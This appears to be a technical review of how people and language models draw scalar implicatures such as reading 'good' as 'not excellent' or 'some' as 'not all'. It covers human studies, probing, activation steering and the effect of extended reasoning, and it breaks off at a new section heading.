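Linguists also call a sentence "evaluative", regardless of approval or disapproval, if it implies that the thing described passes the threshold for its adjective. "Mary is short" is evaluative, but "Mary is shorter than Ann" is not, because both women may be tall. "Ann is as short as Mary" is harder to classify because it seems to suggest that Mary is short, whereas "Ann is as tall as Mary" need not suggest that she is tall. Cong (2022), in *Pre-trained Language Models' Interpretation of Evaluativity Implicature*, tested GPT-3, from 2020, and Macaw, from 2021, on 96 sentences of these kinds. In one version, a detective tells a police chief that "Maria is as short as Sophie",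 and the model says what the chief can conclude. Cong then compared numerical representations of the answer and "Maria is short" to measure their similarity. As in an earlier experiment with 95 people, the plain form ("Maria is short") produced the strongest sign of the inference, and it made no clear difference whether the adjective was positive or negative. The models differed from people on sentences with "as … as". People drew the inference more readily from relative adjectives such as "tall" than from absolute ones such as "full", while the models' answers mostly showed the opposite pattern. The similarity score is a weak measure of inference because an answer can resemble "Maria is short" just by repeating its words, so Cong proposes testing directly whether the answer entails the target sentence.

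## Whether models hear "good" as "not excellent"

Researchers can use scalar diversity to test whether a language model draws scalar implicatures as people do. A model that does should, for example, infer "not excellent" from "good" less often than it infers "not all" from "some".

### How often people draw the inference

In the usual task, a participant reads a remark such as "Mary: The movie is good" and answers the question "Would you conclude from this that Mary thinks the movie is not excellent?" A yes counts as drawing the implicature, and the rate for a word pair is the share of participants who say yes.

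The first large study of this kind, *Scalar diversity* (van Tiel, van Miltenburg and colleagues, 2016), tested 43 pairs of weaker and stronger words. The share of people who took the weaker word to rule out the stronger one ranged from 4% for seven pairs to 100% for two. According to Linglib, an online collection of linguistic findings, hardly anyone took "content" to mean "not happy", while everyone took "cheap" to mean "not free". Only 25 people took one version of the test and 29 took another with fuller sentences, but the rates in the two versions correlated at 0.91.

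Ronai and Xiang (2022), in *Three factors in explaining scalar diversity*, repeated the task with 40 people and 60 pairs, including more verbs and adverbs. The share of participants who drew the inference ranged from 2.5% (one participant) for scared/petrified to 95% for partially/completely, with good/excellent near the middle. Lin, Altshuler and Pierrehumbert (2024) reused these data in *Probing Large Language Models for Scalar Adjective Lexical Semantics and Scalar Diversity* and counted only five of the 32 adjective pairs as reaching 50%. Good/excellent ranked tenth among the adjectives, so fewer than half of the participants must have drawn the inference for it.

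Evaluative pairs differ a good deal in implicature strength. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (Cho, 2026) pooled 121 pairs from four human studies and sorted them into five grades, from A for the strongest implicatures to E for the weakest. Okay/great is in grade A, decent/great in B, nice/great in D and enjoyable/great in E, although the stronger word is the same each time. Good/excellent, good/perfect and adequate/good are all in C. An earlier experiment by Beltrama and Xiang similarly found that "decent" tended to suggest "not good" and "not excellent", but "good" did not suggest "not excellent".

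The percentages vary more between studies than the broad pattern does. The rate for cheap/free was 100% in the first study but 76% in *Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* (Gotzner, Solt and Benz, 2018), which used the same task with 40 people. Testing whether a model ranks the pairs as people do is therefore more informative than testing whether it matches one study's percentage for "good".

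### Why the rates differ

The further apart two words are in meaning, the more reason a listener has to expect the speaker to use the stronger one if it applies. Van Tiel and colleagues asked people how much stronger "She is brilliant" is than "She is intelligent", and found higher implicature rates for pairs that people rated further apart. *A closer look at scalar diversity using contextualized semantic similarity* (Westera and Boleda, 2020) measured similarity with ELMo, a language model from 2018, and found that more similar pairs had lower rates, though the effect was modest.

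Pairs also tend to have higher inference rates when the stronger word is bounded, meaning that it names the end of a scale, as "all", "free" and "impossible" do. "Excellent" names no endpoint, since one excellent film can be better than another. Gotzner and colleagues found an exception in pairs such as clean/spotless, which had low rates. In these pairs, the weaker word already refers to the same endpoint, only less precisely. Pairs whose stronger word is extreme, such as "gigantic", also had lower rates, while negative pairs had higher ones.

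A third proposed cause is availability, meaning how readily the stronger word comes to mind. Van Tiel and colleagues tried four measures of it, and none predicted the implicature rates. Ronai and Xiang had more success by asking 61 people to complete a dialogue in which Sue says "The movie is good" and Mary replies "So you mean it's not ___". After "some", almost everyone supplied "all". After "good", people wrote words like "bad", "terrible" and "overrated", and nobody wrote "excellent", so people who hear "good" may be contrasting it with "bad". Across the word pairs, the share of people who supplied the stronger word correlated with the implicature rate at 0.59.

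None of these causes explains much alone. Distance accounted for 10% of the variation in the 2016 data and boundedness for 3%. Ronai and Xiang's three factors (availability, distance, and the meaning of phrases such as "not excellent") together explained 22.4% of the variation in individual answers. Distance by itself went with higher inference rates, but its coefficient was negative in the combined analysis, so its contribution is unclear. A model therefore could not reproduce the human rates by applying one rule, such as drawing the inference whenever the stronger word is much stronger.

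### When "not excellent" means "bad"

Literally, "not excellent" can describe anything from a very good film to a terrible one, but people usually take it to mean something worse than "good". Linguists call this negative strengthening. Listeners likewise hear "not good" as "bad" and "not tall" as "rather short". One traditional explanation is that "not good" is a more polite way to condemn something, but politeness ratings did not predict the effect in the experiment by Gotzner and colleagues.

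Ronai and Xiang measured the effect by asking people to place films on a scale from 0 to 100. "The movie is good" averaged 69.4 and "The movie is excellent" 89.1, but "The movie is not excellent" averaged only 31.5. In the usual task, a participant may therefore take "good" to mean that the film falls short of excellent, yet reject the conclusion "not excellent" because it sounds like an insult. Her answer is then scored as if she had drawn no implicature.

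Benz, Bombi and Gotzner (2019), in *Scalar diversity and negative strengthening*, tested this possibility on the 2016 word pairs, and Gotzner and colleagues extended the test to 70 pairs of adjectives. They asked one group whether "John is intelligent" suggests he is not brilliant, and another whether "John is not brilliant" suggests he is not intelligent. The table gives some of their results.

| Pair | Weaker word suggests "not" the stronger | "Not" the stronger suggests "not" the weaker |
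| --- | --- | --- |
| cheap/free | 76% | 41% |
| possible/certain | 58% | 30% |
| clean/spotless | 27% | 75% |
| wet/soaked | 24% | 44% |
| large/gigantic | 22% | 74% |
| scared/petrified | 14% | 75% |

Across all 70 pairs, the two rates correlated at −0.62. Benz and colleagues argue that people may draw implicatures more evenly across pairs than their answers suggest, because negative strengthening hides some of them. Negative strengthening probably doesn't account for all of the variation, since some pairs had high rates on both questions, and distance, boundedness and extremeness still helped to predict the implicature rates after Gotzner and colleagues had allowed for it.

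No published study appears to have tested the second question on a language model. The closest may be Cong's 2024 study of manner implicature, the broader class in which Gotzner and colleagues place negative strengthening. Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, cites Cong's study when comparing probabilities with prompted answers, which a later section covers. The 2022 model that Lipkin and colleagues tested may have missed negative strengthening in "not strong", but it had the same trouble with plain "weak".

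The rating task would be easy to give to a current model. If the model placed "not excellent" close to "good", it would be missing the strengthening that people apply. Until someone runs this test, a model's "no" to the good/excellent question is ambiguous in the same way as a person's.

### Why always drawing the inference is no better than never drawing it

Researchers sometimes treat the pragmatic reading as the right answer, so a model scores better the more often it draws the implicature. This is a poor standard because people draw the implicature more often for some words than for others, a pattern called scalar diversity. The rates below are invented to show the problem, and the last column gives the average gap between each row's rates and people's.

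| | some/all | good/excellent | tired/exhausted | Average rate | Average gap from people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 90% | 45% | 15% | 50% | – |
| Model A | 80% | 50% | 20% | 50% | 7 points |
| Model B | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% | 47 points |
| Always draws it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50 points |
| Never draws it | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50 points |

Models A and B have the same average rate as people and agree on "good", but only Model A follows the human order. Model B interprets "some" as possibly including "all", but concludes from "I'm tired" that the speaker isn't exhausted. A study that reported only average rates, or only good/excellent, would find no difference between the models. A rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are the same and −1 when one reverses the other, fully distinguishes them.

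The models in the last two rows are equally far from people only because the human average is 50%. People seldom draw the inference for most adjectives. If a test used such pairs, a model that never drew the inference would look closer to people than one that always did, even though neither model's answers would depend on the words.

### Knowing which word is stronger

A model might fail to follow the human pattern because it doesn't know that "excellent" is stronger than "good". Lin and colleagues ran separate tests of whether models know which word is stronger and whether they take the weaker word to rule out the stronger one. They tested GPT-4, Falcon 7B and two sizes of Flan-T5, all from 2022 or 2023.

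The researchers first tested whether the models could identify which words belong together. Given a phrase such as "warm, if not", a model passed if any of its five most likely next words belonged to the same scale as "warm". GPT-4 passed on 54%, 27% and 50% of the items from three published word lists, the best results overall. To test whether the models could rank words by strength, the researchers compared the probabilities of phrases such as "good but not awesome" and "awesome but not good", of which only the first makes sense. They could not get probabilities from GPT-4, so they asked it which phrase was more natural. Using only the internal representations of adjectives in BERT and RoBERTa, smaller models from 2018 and 2019, they could put up to 70%, 75% and 97% of the word pairs on the three lists in the right order.

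For the implicature test, the researchers took 152 adjective items from three human studies and had each model answer yes or no. They counted yes as the correct answer if at least half of the human participants had said yes, which was true of only 37 items. A program that always answered no would be right 76% of the time. To avoid rewarding that, they used the macro-F1 score, which is the average of one score for yes and one for no. The score for yes combines the share of the model's yes answers that were correct with the share of the 37 yes items it identified, and the score for no works the same way. A perfect macro-F1 is 1, while always answering no would score about 0.43.

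| Model | Accuracy on which word is stronger (three lists) | Agreement with people on implicatures (macro-F1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 7B | 0.45, 0.57, 0.62 | 0.464 |
| Flan-T5-xl (3.5 billion parameters) | 0.68, 0.62, 0.87 | 0.779 |
| Flan-T5-xxl (11 billion parameters) | 0.63, 0.66, 0.79 | 0.816 |
| GPT-4 | 0.67, 0.74, 0.85 | 0.695 |

GPT-4 handled the vocabulary about as well as any other model, or better, but agreed with people on implicatures less than either Flan-T5 model did. It answered no to at least 90% of the items, so it must have missed at least 22 of the 37 implicatures that most people drew. When the researchers let it explain its answers, it wrote that "likely" suggests a high probability but doesn't explicitly rule out certainty. This is correct as a literal reading, but most people took "likely" to imply "not certain".

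Size did not explain the results either. The larger Flan-T5 did worse than the smaller one on two of the three lists of word strength. Falcon also did worse on two lists than BERT-large, a model about a twentieth of its size. Lin and colleagues suggest that training a model to relate one sentence to another may matter more. As a baseline, they predicted people's answers from the probability that GPT-2, a 2019 model, gave the stronger word in its context, a measure close to the idea of availability. Fitted to human answers from other studies, this baseline scored 0.709, slightly better than GPT-4's own answers.

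The study does not report how closely the models' answers correlate with the human rates, so it is weaker evidence about scalar diversity than it may appear. It treats a pair at 48% and a pair at 52% as opposites, although with about 40 participants the difference is one or two people. GPT-4 might have ranked the pairs much as people do and still answered no to nearly all of them, because its threshold for answering yes was higher. The test shows that GPT-4 drew implicatures much less often than people did, but not whether it was more likely to draw them for the pairs where people do so most often.

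The comparison also favoured the open models, because the researchers tried three ways of turning these models' probabilities into answers and reported the best one. The simplest method counted a yes whenever the model gave "yes" a probability of at least one half. On that method, Flan-T5-xl scored 0.695, the same as GPT-4, though Flan-T5-xxl scored 0.812. Falcon's scores on that method match those of a program that always answers no, on all three sets of items. When the researchers instead compared the probability of "yes" only with that of "no", Falcon's scores on two of the three sets matched those of a program that always answers yes. Falcon's apparent willingness to draw implicatures therefore depended almost entirely on how the researchers turned its probabilities into answers.

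### Pushing a model towards the pragmatic reading

If answers are so easily swayed, a researcher might look for the human pattern inside the model instead. Cho's Continuous Interpretive Steering, published in April 2026, does this with four open models from 2024 (LLaMA3, Qwen2, Gemma2 and OLMo). It works with activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

For each of the 121 word pairs, GPT-4o wrote sets of three sentences. One set is "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun", "All pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and "Not all pets prefer to sleep in the sun". The second sentence makes the stronger claim, and Cho calls it the logical variant. The third, the pragmatic variant, states the implicature. Cho took the difference between the activations for the pragmatic and logical variants, using three sets for each word pair, and derived from it a single direction v for all the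 pairs. The method then shifts the activations h(x) of the first sentence, x, along that direction:

h′(x) = h(x) + αv

The number α sets how far the activations are shifted. Cho counts the interpretation as pragmatic if the shifted activations are more similar to those of the pragmatic variant than to those of the logical one. The measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. Cho shifts a copy of the activations, so the model never produces an answer from the shifted version. The results describe the geometry of the model's activations, and nobody has shown that a model steered in this way would answer the good/excellent question differently.

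Without a push, pragmatic interpretations were rare in all four models. Cho then compared a uniform push, which used the same α for every pair, with a graded push, which used the largest α for pairs in grade A and the smallest for those in grade E. Good/excellent therefore got a medium α in the graded push. The table shows the increase in the share of pragmatic interpretations as a range across the four models.

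| Grade | Examples | Rise under the uniform push | Rise under the graded push |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | some/all, okay/great | 0.83–0.93 | 0.83–0.93 |
| B | warm/hot, decent/great | 0.91–0.94 | 0.70–0.92 |
| C | good/excellent, adequate/good | 0.80–0.92 | 0.22–0.69 |
| D | big/enormous, nice/great | 0.88–0.97 | 0.03–0.22 |
| E | pretty/beautiful, enjoyable/great | 0.92–0.98 | 0.00–0.01 |

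Under the graded push, differences between word pairs followed the human grades, but Cho had used those same grades to set the strength of each push. Cho concludes that the models encode graded sensitivity to implicature and that steering can recover it. However, when every pair got the same push, the human order did not appear. In all four models, the rise was larger for grade E than for grade A, although grade A may have started higher and so had less room to rise.

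Some simple algebra shows why a stronger push would produce more pragmatic interpretations whatever the model knew. Let p and l be the activations for a pair's pragmatic and logical variants, each scaled to length 1. The interpretation counts as pragmatic when

h · (p − l) + α v · (p − l) > 0

The first term depends on where the sentence starts. If the pair's own difference, p − l, points roughly the same way as v, the second term grows with α, and a large enough α makes the sum positive. So if Cho had given grade E the largest push and grade A the smallest, the order would probably have reversed. Assigning the grades to pairs at random would be a good control.

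The direction v may also have little to do with implicature. The pragmatic variants deny the stronger word and the logical ones assert it, so much of the difference between them could be the presence of "not". Pushing "The movie is good" in that direction would bring it closer to "The movie is not excellent" even if the model inferred nothing about a speaker. The placement of warm/hot in grade B, the second strongest, is also odd, because Cho's text says that "warm" rarely suggests "not hot".

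Cho also ranked the word pairs by how often each model favoured the pragmatic interpretation, and compared each model's rankings before and after steering. The correlations were between −0.02 and 0.05 for the uniform push and between 0.27 and 0.39 for the graded one. These figures don't directly measure agreement with people. But the results of the graded push largely follow the human grades, so its correlations may mean that the models' rankings were already slightly similar to the human ranking before steering. Part of the correlation would arise anyway, because the shifted activations include the original ones.

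A more direct test for such an order is to compare the pairs' tipping points, the values of α at which their interpretations change from logical to pragmatic. This test doesn't use the grades, so if pairs with high human rates tipped under a weaker push than pairs with low ones, the order would have come from the model.

### Whether steering reveals the model's own ability

One can argue that whatever steering brings out must already have been in the model, because steering does not retrain it and a single direction can't encode separate instructions for 121 word pairs. People also have abilities that they show only when prompted. For example, a reminder to think about what the speaker could have said might help a participant make an inference they would otherwise miss.

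The argument works when the intervention is the same for every pair. If a uniform push had moved some/all easily and tired/exhausted hardly at all, the difference would have had to come from the model, because the push contained no information about how the two pairs differ. But Cho set the graded push separately for each grade, so it did contain that information, and its results can't show that the model had it too.

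Lin and colleagues corrected Flan-T5-xl's answers for a general preference for yes or no. They asked the model the same question with blanks or meaningless fillers in place of the remark and the conclusion, then adjusted all its answers to a given prompt by the same rule. Its score rose from 0.695 to 0.779. The correction contained no information about which word pairs invite an implicature, so the improvement came from knowledge that the model already had and that its uncorrected answers only partly reflected.

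A model can have an ability of its own in this sense without it making any difference to the people who use the model. When someone tells a chatbot that a draft is "good", the model replies as it normally runs. If it doesn't use what its activations encode about "good" and "excellent", it may misread the remark as badly as a model that encodes nothing about them.

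## How extended reasoning changes the reading a model chooses

Many recent language models write out reasoning text, called thinking, before they answer, and users can often switch it off, limit it or extend it. More thinking usually helps with mathematics and code, but it may not help a model understand a remark such as "The film was good". GPT-4's explanation of its answer about "likely", for example, only justified the literal reading. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect in *Entertain, then Cancel* by varying the amount of thinking in 40 open and seven closed models and recording which reading each model chose.

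### What research on people predicts

Linguists have two main accounts of how people infer "not all" from "some". On the effort account, drawing this implicature is an extra step that takes time and attention, so listeners with more of both should draw it more often. On the default-and-cancel account, listeners infer "not all" automatically, then drop the inference if the context or a check of the literal meaning counts against it.

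If extended reasoning affects a model as time and attention affect a person, the effort account predicts more pragmatic readings as reasoning increases. The default-and-cancel account allows for fewer, because a model that reasons longer may check what "some" strictly means and drop the inference "not all". But this account doesn't predict a similar drop for implicatures that depend entirely on the situation. For example, "I wore gloves" can mean "no" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?", but the word "gloves" doesn't suggest "no" by default.

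Experiments on people often use sentences such as "Some elephants are mammals", which is true on the literal reading of "some" ("at least some") and false on the pragmatic one ("some but not all"). Bott and Noveck (2004), in *Some utterances are underinformative*, found that people who called such sentences false took longer than people who called them true. People also chose the pragmatic reading less often when they had to respond quickly. Wim De Neys and Walter Schaeken had participants memorize a pattern of dots while they judged sentences. According to *Child-Like Adults*, a harder pattern reduced pragmatic readings by about 10%. Marty and Chemla (2013) note in *Scalar implicatures* that the harder pattern did not affect judgments of "Some mammals are elephants", which is true on either reading.

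These results favour the effort account, but the evidence is mixed. *The Realization of Scalar Inferences* warns that response times may include the time people take to check a reading against the facts as well as to arrive at it. *'But' Implicatures* describes a study in which people with more working memory tended to give literal answers, perhaps because they suppressed the pragmatic ones.

### Changing only the thinking

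In the main test, a model reads that a speaker said "Some boys play". It then has to judge whether this speaker thinks that not all boys play. A yes counts as the pragmatic reading and a no as the literal one. Kou and colleagues call the share of valid answers that take the pragmatic reading R, and they measure the effect of thinking in percentage points:

ΔR = R(natural thinking) − R(thinking off)

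In the "natural" condition, the model thinks until it stops on its own, up to a limit of 8,192 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In other conditions, the researchers cut the thinking off after a set number of tokens. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same throughout.

Alibaba's Qwen3 models suit this design well, because switching thinking off only adds an empty thinking block to the prompt. Some other models always think, so the researchers gave them an empty thinking block, which their training had not included. For GPT-5, the researchers compared the lowest and highest reasoning effort settings.

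The test sentences covered "some", "or", modal verbs and lexical scales, which are pairs of ordinary words such as good/excellent. The scales came from human studies, including those by van Tiel and Gotzner and their colleagues. Other questions tested presuppositions, metaphors and indirect answers such as the one about gloves.

### "Some" and "or" become more literal

With thinking enabled, 30 of the 40 open models read "some" or "or" more literally. Four read them less literally, five showed no clear change, and one shifted only in the yes/no format. The table shows the change in percentage points for selected models. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval includes zero. For indirect answers, the figure is the change in accuracy.

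| Model | "some" | "or" | Lexical scales | Indirect answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | −37.2 | −61.6 | −7.7 | −0.4* |
| Qwen3-8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +5.5 | +6.5* |
| Qwen3-32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +4.0 | +2.5* |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −16.7* | −22.2 | +15.5 | +10.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −50.0 | −57.6 | −32.9 | +26.0 |
| MiMo-7B-SFT | −60.3 | −40.4 | −23.0 | +20.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | −0.3* | +3.2* |
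| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +7.5 | +6.2* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9* | +41.7 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6* | +20.8 | +2.5* |

For the open models, these results come from only 26 to 33 sentences per word, so the intervals are wide. For "some" in Qwen3-8B, the interval runs from −41.0 to −16.7. The researchers repeated the test on many of the models with 300 sentences per word. In this larger test, Qwen3-8B's share of pragmatic readings fell by 37.7 points for both words, from 38.8% to about 1% for "some".

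With thinking, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by 10.7 points on metaphors and by 17.5 points on a second set of indirect answers, so thinking did not make the models worse at implied meaning in general. The default-and-cancel account predicts this difference between "some" and the inferences that depend on context.

*Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, July 2026) had already reported a similar drop for "some". The researchers took 46 remarks from recorded telephone conversations, such as one about "some places" charging tax, and asked models whether the reading "some, but not all" was true. With thinking, acceptance fell from 100% to 80% in Qwen3-8B, from 89% to 59% in Qwen3-14B and from 80% to 67% in GPT-5.2. It also fell from 89% to 83% in GPT-5.4, a difference of only three remarks. Acceptance stayed at 100% in Qwen3-4B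 and rose from 0% to 98% in the smallest Qwen3 model. Going by average ratings, people accepted the reading for every remark.

In the same study, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B accepted "some, but not all" for every item even when the researchers withheld the speaker's remark. Some models may therefore tend to agree with such statements without inferring anything from the remark, so when thinking removes this reading, it may not be removing an inference. Thinking mostly helped models adjust when a speaker took the implicature back, for instance by adding "I think they all do that now". Qwen3-8B lowered its probability for the original reading in 83% of such cases without thinking and in 96% with it.

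### Answers forced from partial reasoning

When Kou and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B after 128 tokens of thinking, its pragmatic readings of "some" rose by 37.2 points compared with no thinking. The gain shrank to 5.1 points at 512 tokens, and at 1,024 tokens pragmatic readings were 21.8 points below the no-thinking level. The effort account's prediction therefore holds for roughly the first paragraph of thinking and then fails.

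To find where the reading changed, the researchers also cut complete thinking texts at several lengths, from 0 and 32 tokens up to 2,048. At each cut, they closed the thinking block and made the model answer. With 300 "some" sentences, Qwen3-8B chose the pragmatic reading 35.8% of the time from an empty block, 52.0% after 128 tokens and 1.1% at the end. The rise of 16.2 points over the first 128 tokens is smaller than the 37.2-point rise in the first test, possibly because the first test ended the thinking with a sentence about the user's limited time and this one did not. However, that sentence made little difference at 1,024 tokens.

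Kou and colleagues call the pattern "entertain, then cancel". In 67.4% of Qwen3-8B's texts for "some", at least one early cut gave a pragmatic answer and the final answer was literal. Another 31.4% gave a literal answer at every cut. The 67.4% figure is a generous count, because one pragmatic answer at any of up to eight cuts is enough. If each cut had an independent 15% chance of giving a pragmatic answer, about 73% of texts with eight cuts would include one by chance. The rise and fall in the average is better evidence for the pattern, though Qwen3-32B showed only the fall.

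An answer forced partway through a model's reasoning may differ from the one it would have reached without interruption. In Qwen3.5-9B, the pragmatic share of forced answers on lexical scales jumped to about 44% early in the reasoning. The model's probabilities for the two answers changed much less and still favoured the literal one. The interruption may therefore have produced some of the early pragmatic answers.

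Kou and colleagues think the models use their extended reasoning to work out what "some" and "or" strictly entail. In one published example, the thinking text about "Some elephants are mammals" defines "some" as at least one, raises doubts about whether the sentence is precise enough, and changes direction several times. The researchers had predicted that words such as "technically" would come just before the change to a literal reading. Such words did so in only 20.6% of the Qwen3-8B texts that changed, while they appeared in 39.1% of those that did not. The models may still be checking entailment, but this test does not support that explanation.

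### Exceptions and changes of answer format

Because "yes" is always the pragmatic answer in the main test, a model that starts answering "yes" or "no" more often in general can seem to have changed its interpretation. With thinking, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pragmatic readings of "some" rose by 21.2 points in the yes/no format. In a format with three options, its pragmatic readings fell by 5.1 points for "some" and 15.6 for "or". When the researchers reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, its pragmatic readings of logical words fell by 13.0 points. Much of the original rise therefore came from a general tendency to answer "yes" more often.

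DeepSeek-V4 also became more pragmatic with thinking. Its pragmatic readings of "some" rose by 8.9 points in the Pro version and 16.9 in the Flash version. The researchers tested both versions only in the yes/no format, so a greater tendency to answer "yes" could explain the results. GPT-5.4 showed no clear change for "some", but its pragmatic readings of "or" fell by 20.0 points.

Drift could also affect the main finding. When the researchers removed the speaker's sentence, thinking made GPT-5 answer "yes" 26.9 points more often, so a drift towards "yes" would have hidden a literal shift rather than created one. On the reworded question, GPT-5 showed no clear change, while Qwen3-8B became 22.7 points more pragmatic, from a starting point near zero.

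The three-option format avoids "yes" and "no" as labels for the two readings, and 21 of 24 models still became more literal on at least one of the two words. But this format asks whether the second sentence must be true if the first is, which is a question about logic. The correct answer is then "not necessarily", so a model that thinks longer should choose it more often. The main question asks what the speaker believes, which is closer to ordinary understanding.

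### Why "good" may behave differently

The results for lexical scales matter most for evaluative words. With thinking, pragmatic readings of these word pairs rose by 5.5 points in Qwen3-8B and 7.5 in GPT-5, while readings of "some" and "or" became more literal. Pragmatic readings of the pairs fell in several smaller or distilled models (models trained on the output of a larger one), by 7.7 points in Qwen3-4B, 17.2 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and 32.9 in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

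Checking strict entailment doesn't explain the rises. "Good" does not entail "not excellent", just as "some" does not entail "not all", so a model that checked for entailment would reject both inferences. One possible explanation is that logic textbooks define "some" as "at least one", a definition that probably appears many times in models' training data, while "good" has no equivalent definition. Kou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

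The starting points suggest a simpler explanation for the mixture of rises and falls in the Qwen3 models.

| Model | Lexical scales, thinking off | Lexical scales, natural thinking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.0% | 8.8% |

All three models end at about the same rate, 9 or 10%. Qwen3-4B appears to become more literal, and the other two more pragmatic, mainly because they started on opposite sides of that rate. Qwen3-8B also started at 4.9%, so its rate could fall by at most 4.9 percentage points, while the rate for "some" began much higher.

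Even after the rise, Qwen3-8B gave a pragmatic reading for only about one lexical item in ten. People seldom draw the inference for many adjective pairs, but their rate for good/excellent is far above one in ten. The published averages combine all the pairs, so they don't show how thinking changed the rate for good/excellent. The researchers planned to compare each pair's rate with the human rate but did not run that analysis, so the rise could have come from pairs for which people seldom draw the inference.

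GPT-5's rise of 7.5 points is also uncertain, because "yes" is the pragmatic answer here too, and a general drift toward "yes" would produce the same rise. The published checks for drift cover only logical words, where thinking made GPT-5 much more likely to answer "yes" even without the speaker's sentence. On a separate set of gradable adjectives, GPT-5's average did not change. The evidence that extended reasoning preserves the pragmatic reading of "good" is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes models read "some" literally.

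### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues published their predictions alongside the outcomes, and several failed. The effort account predicted more pragmatic readings of "some" and "or" with full-length thinking, but most models gave fewer. The default-and-cancel account did better, but a planned test that combined all the scalar sentences from one source failed its criterion because Qwen3-14B's average changed by only +0.5 points. A third account predicted that thinking would make small models more literal and large ones more pragmatic. The direction of the effect did not change consistently with model size, and Qwen3-32B had one of the largest drops in pragmatic readings.

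The researchers also tried to imitate the human experiments on memory load by placing 2,048 words of unrelated text before the question, with thinking turned off. Pragmatic readings of logical words fell from 22.6% to 14.2% in Qwen3-8B but rose from 14.5% to 20.9% in Qwen3-14B. Extra text in a prompt may be a poor substitute for having to remember a pattern of dots, so these results are weak evidence for or against either account.

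### When in training the literal default appears

The researchers expected the literal tendency to come from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program can check, as in mathematics. To test this, they turned thinking off and compared versions of the same models saved at different stages of training.

In OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the drop came earlier. The original model, trained only to predict text, read "some" pragmatically 75.6% of the time, but this fell to 39.7% after training on examples of thinking. In versions that went straight from the original model to reinforcement learning on mathematics, the figure was still 78.2%. In Tülu-3, a related model, it fell from 46.2% to 14.1% during preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer.

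In OLMo-3, training on thinking examples also reduced pragmatic readings of lexical scales, from 39.5% to 5.3%, and reinforcement learning did not restore them. For a word such as "good", this change in the default reading is much larger than most effects of switching thinking on.

Training on thinking examples does not always have this result. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from another model's reasoning, read "some" pragmatically 85.9% of the time, compared with 41.0% for the original model. The content of the examples may matter more than whether they include reasoning, but the comparisons can't isolate the cause.

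### Recovering the pragmatic reading

If the pragmatic reading appears early and then disappears, one remedy is to use the early answer. Kou and colleagues tried this on questions about what a speaker who says "some" or "or" believes, taking the answer after 128 tokens of thinking and ignoring the rest. On new test items, the rate of pragmatic answers rose from 1.2% to 20.5% for Qwen3-8B and from 2.2% to 8.1% for a distilled DeepSeek model. Literal accuracy on other questions stayed the same, but only because the method was not applied to them. Using the method also requires identifying in advance which questions need the early answer. Four other remedies that the researchers had planned from the start failed their tests.

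*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports a related benefit from shorter thinking in tasks about other people's beliefs and desires. Limiting the length of responses improved performance. Errors were also concentrated in longer responses, but this is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because harder questions may lead to longer responses.

Directing a model's thinking toward the speaker's intent can also increase pragmatic readings. When Kou and colleagues began Qwen3.5-9B's thinking with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, its pragmatic readings of "some" rose from 1.3% to 44.9%, slightly more than with thinking off. A neutral sentence about careful reasoning raised them to only 11.5%. In Qwen3-8B, the sentence about intent produced 12.8%, only slightly more than the 9.0% from a sentence about strict logic.

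*PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to reason this way. A model first wrote practice questions, then answered them by comparing what the speaker said with what they would have said if they had meant something else. The researchers trained the model on its successful answers, leaving out the instruction to make this comparison, and then used reinforcement learning to reward correct interpretations. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose by an average of 5.4 points across three tests of pragmatic understanding, and from 73.4% to 80.5% on one of them. Without the comparison, the same procedure reached 77.5% on that test, so more than half of the gain there came from other parts of the training.

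These tests mostly measure inferences from context, which ordinary thinking already tends to improve. Kou and colleagues therefore tested the trained model on logical words. With natural thinking, it chose the pragmatic reading for 19.2% of "some" sentences and 21.2% of "or" sentences, compared with 0.0% and 1.0% for the original Qwen3-8B. With thinking switched off, the original model chose the pragmatic reading more often, for 29.5% and 37.4%. The training had reduced the tendency of thinking to produce literal readings, but had not removed it.

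### Whether a literal answer is an error

A literal answer to a single sentence is not necessarily a mistake. *Some Differences in Some* found that some people consistently interpret "some" as possibly including "all", others consistently take it to mean "not all", and a third group switches between the two. People reading a contract or a logic problem may also want the literal reading.

But even when the words allow both readings, one answer to a question about what the speaker believes can be better than the other, depending on what the speaker knows. Kou and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a speaker had checked either every object or only a few, then asked a panel to judge 24 of them. The panel found "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked every object and all of them fitted the description, and acceptable whenever the speaker had checked only a few.

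In Qwen3-32B with thinking, pragmatic readings were only 4.2 points more common when the speaker had checked everything than when they had not. In gpt-oss-120b, this difference fell from 84.0 points at low effort to 62.5 at high effort. Although this is only one model, its result is harder to defend as a legitimate preference for the literal reading, because the extra thinking made it less responsive to what the speaker knew.

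The practical harm of a misreading also depends on what the speaker knows. Suppose a programmer tells an assistant that "some of the tests failed". If she has read the full test report, an assistant that thinks all of them may have failed might start looking for a fault in the whole system. If she has seen only the first few results, it is safer for the assistant to read "some" literally, as "some and possibly all".

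## Inferring what a speaker thinks behind a polite or exaggerated evaluation

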